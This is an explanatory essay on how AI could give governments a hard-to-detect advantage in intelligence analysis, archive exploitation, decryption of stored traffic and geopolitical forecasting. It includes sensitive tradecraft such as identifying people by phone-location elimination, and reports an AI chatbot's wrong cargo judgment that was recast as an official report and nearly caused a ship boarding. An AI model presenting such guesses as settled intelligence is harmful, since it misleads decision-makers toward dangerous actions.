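# AI in intelligence analysis and strategic planning as an advantage that is hard to detect

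## What is a low-signature advantage in intelligence and strategy?

A low-signature advantage is a capability that improves its owner's results while giving rivals little to observe. Here, the capability is artificial intelligence (AI) that reads evidence, forecasts events and plans strategy better than anything rivals have. A government with such a system could learn more from the satellite pictures and intercepted messages in its own archives, and could enter a negotiation with a better idea of what the other side will accept. A company could do much the same with its competitors' filings, prices and job advertisements. Because the gain is in better judgments, outsiders see at most the decisions that follow, and they cannot easily tell whether a good decision came from a machine, a gifted analyst or luck.

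The word *signature* comes from technical intelligence, where it means a measurable physical mark, such as the heat of a missile's exhaust, that lets an observer identify an object or event. *What is Intelligence?*, an introduction by ODNI, the office that heads the US intelligence agencies, counts the measurement of such marks as a separate discipline. Judging how well a capability can be hidden requires a broader meaning, which is any outward trace that lets others detect the capability or its use. Examples include a large electricity bill, a hiring drive or an implausible run of good guesses. A low-signature capability still leaves some traces.

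### From a question to a decision

Governments keep intelligence services because leaders cannot be everywhere. *AI and Expertise*, written under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on others to observe events and interpret them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides this work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. These steps fit together to answer a question such as whether a hostile neighbour will mobilise its army in the next three months.

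In planning, staff turn the leader's worry into specific things to look for, such as particular rail lines, reserve units or ministries. They first check what the agencies already hold, and then collection, the gathering of raw material, fills the gaps. Three kinds of data matter most for AI because they arrive in bulk and computers can read them. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted transmissions between people or between machines, such as the radio traffic of a divisional headquarters. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, including radar pictures, and might show a rail yard filling with flatcars. Open-source intelligence comes from whatever anyone can read or buy, such as newspapers, broadcasts, websites, commercial databases or a provincial hospital's public tender for blood supplies.

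Little of this is usable as it arrives. Agencies first have to decode the messages, translate the broadcasts and turn sensor readings into pictures, a step they call processing. This is the first step where AI is useful. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2024) quotes Robert Cardillo, former head of the US agency for satellite imagery, as saying that going through twenty years' worth of commercial satellite pictures alone by hand would take eight million analysts. No service employs anything like that number, so most of the pictures would go unexamined without software.

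Analysis means working out what the collected material means and what is likely to happen next. Flatcars may mean a war, an exercise or a good harvest. The analyst considers them alongside the radio traffic and the hospital tender, compares all of this with what the neighbour did in earlier years, and writes down a judgment, often with alternative scenarios. AI can do part of this too. SCSP (2025), a US think tank on technology and national security, identified two uses as the most promising for strategic warning. One is tracking the indicators of conflict more accurately by using more data and more types of data. The other is laying out possible outcomes straight after a shock, particularly in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, expect models to eventually combine satellite images, phone-location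 traces, social media records and documents in one system that an official can question directly, though their own test of the idea was preliminary.

The finished assessment then goes to the leader, in the American case often through the President's Daily Brief. AI can help again here with decision support, which is advice to a decision-maker on options, likely responses and consequences. For example, the leader may need to know whether a private warning would stop the mobilisation or speed it up, or whether moving a brigade to the border would give the neighbour its pretext. Such advice has long been part of intelligence work, and ODNI includes assessing the probable outcomes of policy options among the purposes of intelligence. The work is evaluated throughout, and the leader's next question starts the cycle again.

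Real agencies don't strictly follow the six steps in order, and AI may make that order obsolete. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time, with each adjusting to the others. This would improve speed as much as accuracy, and speed can be very valuable. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a system that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. It combined intercepts with satellite images and reports from raids and patrols. Processing the data in the theatre of war cut the wait for information from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

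### Why it matters that the data already exist

AI could also help with collection, by steering satellites or choosing whom to listen to, but new collection risks detection. Other states track satellites in orbit, an agent may approach the wrong person, and a target who suspects an eavesdropper changes ciphers. A government that uses AI to reanalyze intelligence it already holds avoids these risks. It needs only computing power and people with access to the archive, and it does nothing that the rival whose messages are stored there could notice.

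Convery points out that better collection adds to the material that analysts must get through. A service that has collected well for years therefore probably has a good deal in its archive that nobody has read closely. But no reader, however good, can find an order that the neighbour's general staff has not yet written, and a leader who decides late leaves little to find.

Weapons and published discoveries are much easier for others to see than an advantage in analysis or planning. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught the radioactive debris on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, nothing equivalent is likely to detect the first deployment of a superintelligent AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released the mathematical results in *Sharing AI progress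 in mathematics* in October 2026 with papers that anyone can read and, for many of the results, proofs that a computer can check.

Much of the worry concerns AI systems that are *superhuman*, meaning better than the best human experts or teams at a particular task, though not necessarily at every task. Machines have long met this standard in some areas. Grossman and Goldman note that calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for fifty or sixty years. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is now surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain. Intelligence work requires judging each domain separately. A system that translates a million intercepts overnight, which no team of linguists can do, may still be worse than a veteran desk officer at guessing how a nervous general will behave.

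AI can also provide a useful advantage when it is well short of superhuman, because what matters is being better than the rival. Grossman and Goldman base their idea of "analytic superiority" on this comparison. Their term is broader than low-signature advantage, however, because it includes degrading the adversary's data and models, which the adversary can discover.

### Ultra, and the difference between secrets and conclusions

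The standard precedent is Ultra, the intelligence the Allies gained by breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German military messages enciphered on machines such as the Enigma, and a small circle of commanders received the contents under strict precautions. The German forces kept relying on the machines until the end of the war, and the British public learned the story only in the 1970s. Ultra shows that a great power can hold a large intelligence advantage for years without its enemy recognising it.

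Ultra is a poor precedent in one respect, because it supplied secret facts, such as where a submarine was, how much fuel an army had, or when an attack would come. Better analysis may supply only better conclusions from facts that both sides already have.

An invented calculation shows how far conclusions alone can diverge. Two powers, rivals of each other, are watching the same neighbour. Suppose that states in its position mobilise in 5 per cent of three-month periods (the base rate, or how often a thing happens in general), so that the odds start at 1 to 19. Both powers know about the crowded rail yard, a sight three times as likely before a mobilisation as at other times, and about cancelled army leave, which is twice as likely. Multiplying the odds by 3 and by 2 gives 6 to 19, a probability of 24 per cent. Both powers also have the hospital's tender, which is on the internet. The first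 power's analysts take it for routine and stay at 24 per cent. The second power's AI has compared it with ten years of tenders and found that orders of this kind are eight times as likely before a mobilisation. Its odds rise to 48 to 19, or about 72 per cent. (The sum treats the three signs as independent evidence, which real signs seldom are.)

Neither power in the example has a secret source, so it is harder for the rival to close the gap by cutting off information. Germany could have ended much of Ultra by replacing its cipher machines, had it known about the codebreaking. A state cannot easily withdraw ten years of hospital tenders, and would not know that those were the records that mattered. But the conclusion is less certain than a secret fact. At 72 per cent, the neighbour stays at home more than one time in four, while an intercepted mobilisation order comes close to settling the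 matter. A leader with only the estimate may reasonably hedge, and so gain less from the advantage than a leader with a source like Ultra.

The distinction between the two is not always clear in practice. If an AI system searches old intercepts and finds an order that no analyst had noticed, the result is a secret fact, and the rival could close its source.

### How a covert lead could arise

A covert lead is a large advantage in AI capability that its holder keeps secret. Normal AI development already produces a modest version of this. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months as internal models before their public release. The evaluation group METR objected to this secrecy in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), arguing that laboratories expose the public to risks it does not know about by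 announcing models only on release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's mathematical results also came from an internal model that it had not yet released. OpenAI published those results, whereas a developer that wanted a covert lead would have kept both the results and the model's existence secret.

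Caution, like commercial secrecy, can widen the gap between a company's internal and public models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. The company announced the pause publicly, but a foreign government would not learn from the announcement how good the unreleased models are.

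The known leads in AI are short. Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He runs one of these companies and can only estimate what the others hold back. If his figures are roughly right, a covert lead today would last long enough to matter in a crisis or a trade negotiation, but not as long as Ultra's, which lasted for years. The lead could grow if AI began to speed up AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment* discusses a scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see explosive progress, while the public has models that are months behind.

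A better model does not become an intelligence advantage on its own, either. Grossman and Goldman insist that a working model in use beats a better one still in the laboratory, and an AI company normally has no archive of intercepts for its model to analyze. An advantage is more likely to arise when a government gets early access to a company's best system, or builds its own, and connects it to intelligence data and to the staff who brief the leader. Some governments may be well placed to learn what companies have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds little guidance on what specific information developers should disclose about internal models, but notes that new rules in California, New York and the European Union call for periodic private reports. The authorities at home can therefore know about a model that a rival abroad does not know about.

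We have yet to explain why this kind of advantage leaves so few traces and what could still reveal it to a rival who is looking for it.

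## What can AI find in data that has already been collected?

AI can read material in an intelligence archive that nobody had time to read, transcribe and translate speech, spot changes in pictures, and link records in separate files. It can also help an intelligence service re-examine old material with methods that did not exist when the service collected it. The kind of work affects both how much a service gains and what kind of mistake it risks.

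### Reading what nobody had time to read

Suppose an intelligence service has ten million intercepted messages and an analyst needs two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 200 people. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each message is a thousand tokens long and a million tokens cost one dollar, a model can read them all for 10,000 dollars. These figures are invented, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, the service could afford to read everything, and to read it again when the leader's question changes.

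Most of this reading is sorting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the research, describes a test of seven chatbots on Twitter posts about computer security. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, sorted the posts into two classes with an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that deserved it with the share of deserving items that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1.) The chatbots did roughly 25 per cent worse than specialised software at picking out names, which an intelligence analyst often needs more than sorted posts. These scores are out of date, since today's models are much stronger.

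Even a very good sorter struggles when what it is looking for is rare. Say that 1,000 of the ten million messages matter, and that a model catches 94 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 940 useful messages and about 100,000 useless ones. Together these are only about a hundredth of the archive, so a slower and more careful model can go through them again. But the other 60 useful messages will stay in the discarded pile without anyone knowing they are there.

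An AI system needs less computing power to answer questions about an archive if it fetches only the passages that seem relevant. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance pictures by checking them against a technical manual. The software splits the manual into overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and fetches the 20 closest pieces. A second model ranks these more thoroughly and passes at most the best five to a language model, which writes an answer with references to the manual.

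On a ten-question test about radio waves and antennas, the system matched the analysts' score of 8 and took 7.1 minutes, compared with their average of 26.5. Only four analysts took part in this pilot, and they worked without the system, so the result does not show how much it would help an analyst. The equipment matters more for secrecy. The system ran offline on a workstation with a laptop graphics chip. An intelligence service could use something similar without building a data centre that a rival's satellites might photograph, although the rival could build such a system just as easily.

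Fetching passages can miss clues that matter for strategic warning. In the earlier example of the neighbour preparing for war, the best clue was a hospital's order for blood supplies. A question about troop movements would probably not retrieve that order, because the two have little in common. A model that reads every tender and notes anything unusual is more likely to find it, but it has to read many irrelevant tenders as well.

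### Speech and foreign languages

People can listen to a recording only a little faster than the speakers talked. A linguist who listens for 1,300 hours a year would need 77 years to get through 100,000 hours of telephone calls. Software can transcribe, translate and index the recordings. A desk officer who doesn't speak the language can then search for a village or a surname across years of calls that nobody has heard.

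If transcription software gets 95 words in 100 right, and its mistakes fall at random, it will transcribe a twenty-word sentence perfectly only about 36 per cent of the time. The gist usually survives. But the words an analyst cares about most, such as surnames, nicknames for units, map references and private code words, also appear least often in a model's training data, so it is more likely to get them wrong. A sensible intelligence service therefore keeps the audio and has a linguist listen to the few minutes that seem to matter. This still saves nearly all of the listening, but the service must employ people who know the language.

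### Changes in pictures

To find change in satellite pictures, the software lines up two pictures of the same place, allows for differences in the sun's angle, the season and the camera, and marks the changes that remain. It then sorts the marked objects into types, such as tanker aircraft or missile launchers, and counts them. An archive is especially useful because it shows what is normal. For example, twenty tankers on an airfield stand out if ten years of pictures show that the airfield has never held more than eight.

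MizarVision, a Hangzhou company founded in 2021, has shown some of this in public. Before the 2026 war with Iran, its images of the American build-up appeared in posts on Chinese and Western social media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. The posts listed the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and tracked two aircraft carriers on their way to the region. Anyone with other images of those bases could check the counts.

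The firm's larger claims are harder to check. It advertises that it followed the American build-up before the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro "months in advance", and that it can track American medium-range missiles in the Pacific in real time. Someone in China's private defence industry who knows the platform told the newspaper that the firm uses AI on publicly available Western images and has no real-time access to American imaging. The American satellite company Planet Labs said MizarVision is not a customer and that the images it posted during the war did not come from Planet's satellites.

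### Linking records across sources

Linking joins facts about the same person, ship or unit that different agencies filed under different names. A freighter may appear under one name in a port register, under another in an insurance database and as an unidentified shape in a radar image. Software can match the three records by length, route and date.

Searches of existing data identify people mainly by elimination. Suppose an unknown officer was in three known places at three known times, and one phone in a hundred would have been in each place by chance. In a region with two million phones, 20,000 would match the first place, 200 would also match the second, and about two strangers' phones would match all three, along with the officer's own. No single record is enough to identify the officer, and even the combined records leave three candidates, two of them innocent. The calculation also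 assumes that the three coincidences are independent, but a driver or a colleague may have made the same trips.

Jing'an Technology, also of Hangzhou, claims to have done this with the American armed forces. Most large merchant ships and many aircraft broadcast their identity and position, and websites collect the signals. Jing'an said on Chinese social media that it cross-checked large amounts of this data within a few days in late January and early February 2026. It says it located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft, and recorded over 100,000 movements. It also released what it called a recording of communications between two American B-2 stealth bombers, and later deleted it.

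No official has confirmed these figures. American officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they doubted Chinese firms could get into the communications of stealth aircraft, though one official worried about the intent even if the capability was not there yet. Dennis Wilder, a former senior CIA official for East Asia, suggested that Chinese intelligence was under pressure and might use such firms to show that it can see American aircraft. Other analysts noted that the operation against Maduro surprised Beijing. Ships and aircraft can be tracked from public signals, so the general claim is believable, but the claim about the bombers' conversation is much less so. Firms also have a commercial reason to advertise a capability that an intelligence service would want to keep secret. The public claims are therefore a poor guide to China's most advanced capabilities.

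A better-documented case involves Iran. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that Anthropic cut off an Iran-linked user of its Claude models who was building software to identify and track American naval positions from public information. The material included transponder codes, queries for commercial satellite pictures and details of military personnel. Anthropic could report this because the user had worked through its own service. If the user had run a downloaded model on a private machine, no provider would have seen the work.

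Kruus and colleagues consider what happens when a state links all the data it has. They describe a country with "CIA analysts in a data-center", and expect strategic competition to depend increasingly on how capable a country's models are and how much they cost to run. They tested the idea with an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much AI adds to what people can do without it. They also classified the "ground truth" questions, those with a factual answer, that such systems will be able to handle.

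The study is preliminary and, like any experiment of this kind, can only score questions whose answers the experimenters already know or can find out. This method suits questions such as where a unit was last Tuesday or who owns a ship, but it suits questions about intentions much less well. How well AI forecasts a leader's decisions is a separate question.

### Venona, and messages that became readable later

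An intelligence service can also return to material it collected but could not read at the time. The best-known example is Venona, the American project that decrypted Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. US Army codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia began work in February 1943 on telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad. Many turned out to be reports from Soviet spies.

Soviet clerks replaced the words of a message with numbers from a codebook. They then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and the receiver had copies of. If clerks use each page once and then destroy it, nobody can break the cipher, with or without AI, because every possible message fits the numbers equally well. But early in 1942, with the German army deep inside the Soviet Union, the makers of the pads printed tens of thousands of pages twice.

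Duplicate pad pages are dangerous because a codebreaker can subtract one encrypted message from another to cancel out the pad, leaving a result that depends only on the two original messages. For example, a clerk who adds the pad group 5839 to the code group 4172, digit by digit without carrying, sends 9901. A clerk elsewhere with a duplicate of the same page adds 5839 to a different code group, 2650, and sends 7489. If a codebreaker subtracts 7489 from 9901, digit by digit without borrowing, the result is 2522, the same as subtracting 2650 from 4172.

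The codebreakers first had to find pairs of telegrams encrypted with the same key pages. Ten thousand telegrams form nearly fifty million pairs, so they searched for matches with punched-card machines. Late in 1943 Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the military, found signs of duplicate pages in the trade messages. The team then had to reconstruct the codebooks, largely by guessing words from their context. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

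The project ran until 1980 and recovered all or part of about 3,000 messages, a small share of what the army had intercepted. The codebreakers could read about half of the 1944 traffic between Soviet intelligence in New York and Moscow, but less than 2 per cent of the traffic from 1942 or 1945.

Venona shows that an archive, unlike a live source, remains readable after the adversary learns of it. Soviet intelligence learned of the project in the late 1940s from two of its agents, William Weisband, who worked at Arlington Hall, and the British official Kim Philby. Moscow could change its ciphers, but it could not take back the telegrams the Americans already had. It could only try to protect the people the telegrams would expose. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet spy, fled in May 1951, just before his interrogation was due to begin.

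Venona also shows why speed matters. The decrypts led investigators to the physicist Klaus Fuchs in September 1949, after his information had already helped the Soviets to test their first atomic bomb. AI would probably have shortened the work, because computers are now good at comparing millions of pairs and guessing words from context. It could not have read the messages encrypted with pages that the Soviets used only once.

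### Stored encrypted traffic

Modern encryption does without pads by letting two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key through an exchange that anyone can overhear. The exchange relies on mathematics that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone has publicly shown, too slow to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. To read the encrypted messages that follow, an eavesdropper who has recorded them and the exchange needs only a fast way of solving the hard problem. If someone finds one ten years later, the recorded messages become readable.

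How much recorded traffic an eavesdropper can read depends on how the computers set up their encryption keys. In some older systems, a single long-lasting key protected all the traffic to a server, so solving one problem could open years of recordings. Newer systems make a fresh key for each conversation, so the eavesdropper may have to solve a separate problem for each one. If each solution took substantial resources, an intelligence service would pick its targets, perhaps an embassy's traffic in the week before a summit.

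AI has made this a practical concern. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards (encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers) set by NIST, the US standards agency.

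The risk to archives is an inference from how encryption works. If the weaknesses lead to a practical attack, anyone who has both the attack and recordings protected by the affected methods could read those recordings. The companies did not name an algorithm, mention stored traffic, or claim that anyone can now read encrypted messages.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, went further than the statement. According to this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI testing centre that they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did. The conversations had been going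 on since the summer and stayed secret for months.

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat, though researchers expected the attacks to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

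New encryption does not protect messages that a rival has already recorded. A diplomatic cable sent in 2020 that must stay secret until 2045 is at risk from any attack that someone develops in those 25 years, even if the sender changed its encryption in 2027. An intelligence service with a working attack and a large archive could therefore warn the world that the old encryption was weak, lose access to future messages, and still read the old ones. There is no public evidence that any service is in this position. If one were, reading the messages would leave no trace on the senders' computers, and the senders could do no more about it than Moscow could about Venona.

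### What agencies and armed forces were using in 2026

American agencies have been fairly open about wanting AI for this work but have said much less about results. In 2024 the best-known tool was Osiris, a CIA system that wrote annotated summaries of open-source material and answered questions about it. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used it, but that it ran only on unclassified and publicly or commercially available data. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend", insightful but liable to make things up.

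Ambitions have since grown. The NSA, which specializes in signals intelligence, wants to use AI to search the data it already holds. Its cybersecurity chief said that tasks that take days or weeks will be done "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. This is still a plan, and the agency has published nothing that would let outsiders measure the gain. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has ruled out waiting for a risk-free approach to new technology, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without deeper change, the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it.

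The NSA also wants access to "all" AI models and has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing them, though its deputy director would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei adds that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The agency therefore sees some of the best models before their release, and it also holds one of the world's largest stores of intercepts. Nobody has reported that it goes beyond testing unreleased models and uses them on that archive, but few other organisations come as close to having both the models and the data that a covert advantage requires.

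The armed forces are also adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to the strike itself. Pentagon officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that the military had kept immediate access to the most advanced systems despite a ban on Anthropic. One said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. If that is typical, American military users get commercial models almost as soon as everyone else, though this does not show how soon they learn to rely on them sensibly.

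The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the most prominent military system. It brings satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence together on one screen and helps staff to choose targets. Press reports during the Iran war described Anthropic's Claude as part of the system. The reports show that a general-purpose language model was used close to the centre of a large military campaign, but they do not show how much it improved targeting.

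### A false report and a missed note

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, gives the clearest account of such a system going wrong. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Then officials checked the underlying intelligence and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

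According to Schuler, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, the kind of linking that makes these systems attractive, and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made the chatbot's guess look like an agency's considered judgment.

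CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No official has publicly confirmed the story.

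If the story is right, it illustrates the problem of rare events. Hardly any ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even if a good system examines thousands of manifests, most of its alarms about such parts will be false. A person has to check each alarm against the original intercepts and documents, which takes up some of the time the AI saved. The military had no single standard for such checks. Research has also neglected automatic report writing, the step that made the error persuasive. Only one of the 37 core papers in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* evaluated it.

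The missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, is harder to interpret. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two central failures: staff missed an intelligence analyst's note about the site, and systems that held relevant information did not exchange it. The military was working from outdated target data.

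Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. The Decoder says the strike took place during a war in which, according to earlier reports, the US military used AI for target selection on a large scale for the first time. Other press reports blamed people for failing to keep the target database current, rather than the AI. Both may be partly right, since software that ranks targets quickly leaves people less time to check how old an entry is.

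The military already had the correct information, in a note that the people choosing targets did not see. A system that linked every note to every target might have caught the error, and the Pentagon hopes that AI will close such gaps. But AI that works only from the target list will repeat any mistakes in it faster than people can check them.

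## How well does AI forecast political and military events?

By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting public events about as accurately as the best human teams, and much faster. The evidence comes from contests in which the questions are precise, the information is mostly public, and the outcomes are known within months. Intelligence services rarely work under such conditions, so the results only partly apply to them.

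### How forecasts are scored

Scoring a forecast requires a probability and a precise question with a deadline, such as whether the neighbour in the earlier example will call up its reserves by 31 March. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over a forecaster's questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

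A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance that a neighbouring country will mobilise scores 0.09 if it does, because (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 85 per cent scores 0.0225 or 0.7225. The extra confidence lowers the score by 0.0675 when it is right and raises it by 0.2325 when it is wrong, so it improves the average score only if such events happen more than 77.5 per cent of the time. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

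The score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they put at 70 per cent happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who says "5 per cent" every quarter about a state that mobilises in one quarter out of twenty is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so they will never give the leader any warning.

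When events are rare, a forecaster with no skill can earn a Brier score of about 0.05 by always predicting that nothing will happen. That is better than superforecasters score on the main public test. Brier scores can therefore be compared only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or after correcting for the questions' difficulty.

### How well people forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political experts in the 1980s. The specialists turned out to be barely better than dart-throwing chimps, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

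Working intelligence analysts have done much better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and two outside experts later judged what had happened. Ninety-four per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the overall frequency of events. By a related measure, the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best experts in Tetlock's study.

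The analysts wrote their own questions, though, and some look easy. In one example, they judged it "almost certain" that distrust between a country and an armed group would keep them from a closer alliance. A follow-up on 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill. But since nobody outside the service answered the same questions, the figures can't show whether the analysts were better than other good forecasters.

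Tournaments solve that problem by giving everyone the same questions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the best-known series. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers two years of it, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over time, which luck would not explain. Reasoning ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness and training in probability all predicted accuracy. Teams did roughly 10 per cent better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. Tetlock called the best forecasters "superforecasters", and AI is now usually compared with them.

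### How an AI forecasting system works

A language model on its own has no information about events after its training ended. A forecasting system therefore runs the model inside a program, often called a scaffold, that takes it through research and estimation in stages. An official could ask such a system, for example, whether a neighbouring country will call up its reserves by 31 March.

One of the strongest systems, built by the company Cassi AI, first generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For a question about military mobilisation, the sub-questions might include how often the state has mobilised before, whether an exercise is due, and whether the finance ministry has released emergency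 money.

Searching works best when each query can depend on what the last one found. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model, called agents, research the same question independently. Each agent's next search depends on its earlier results, so one may follow railway timetables while another reads speeches.

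Each agent then gives a probability. The forecasting website Metaculus prints the instructions for its own simple bots in *FutureEval Spring Results*. The model must note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions also include a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

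The system's forecasts vary from run to run, so it combines several. Suppose five runs give 10, 11, 12, 15 and 45 per cent. The average is about 19 and the median is 12. The 45 may be a mistake, or that run may be the only one that found the crucial document. Alur and colleagues found that a language model asked to choose a final number from such forecasts did worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when they told it to find out why the runs disagreed and to search again. In this example, it might check whether the trains that led to the 45 per cent forecast belong to an annual exercise.

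The last step corrects language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50 per cent. A model may give 60 per cent when the evidence supports 85, so a fixed rule pushes every forecast away from the middle. Mandel and Barnes tried a similar rule on the forecasts of their human analysts, who were also too cautious. It raises the odds to the power 2.2, so that 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1) becomes about 92 per cent (odds of 11 to 1). This cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But they fitted the rule to outcomes they already knew, and they warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying it.

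Extra computing can improve forecasts. In all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared, the version that reasoned for longer scored higher. Speed is a larger advantage. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. The system he works with, from the company Preseen, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one tournament question.

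### Where AI stood in late 2026

AI forecasting has improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did no better than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. By October 2026 the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and superforecasters scored 68.9. According to Harford, perfect foresight would score 100, answering 50 per cent every time would score 50, and ordinary people average 62.8. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so both the systems and the superforecasters are still far from perfect.

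The human score, however, dates from July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment, which the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that make them good, and that many of the questions concern sports or climate records. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

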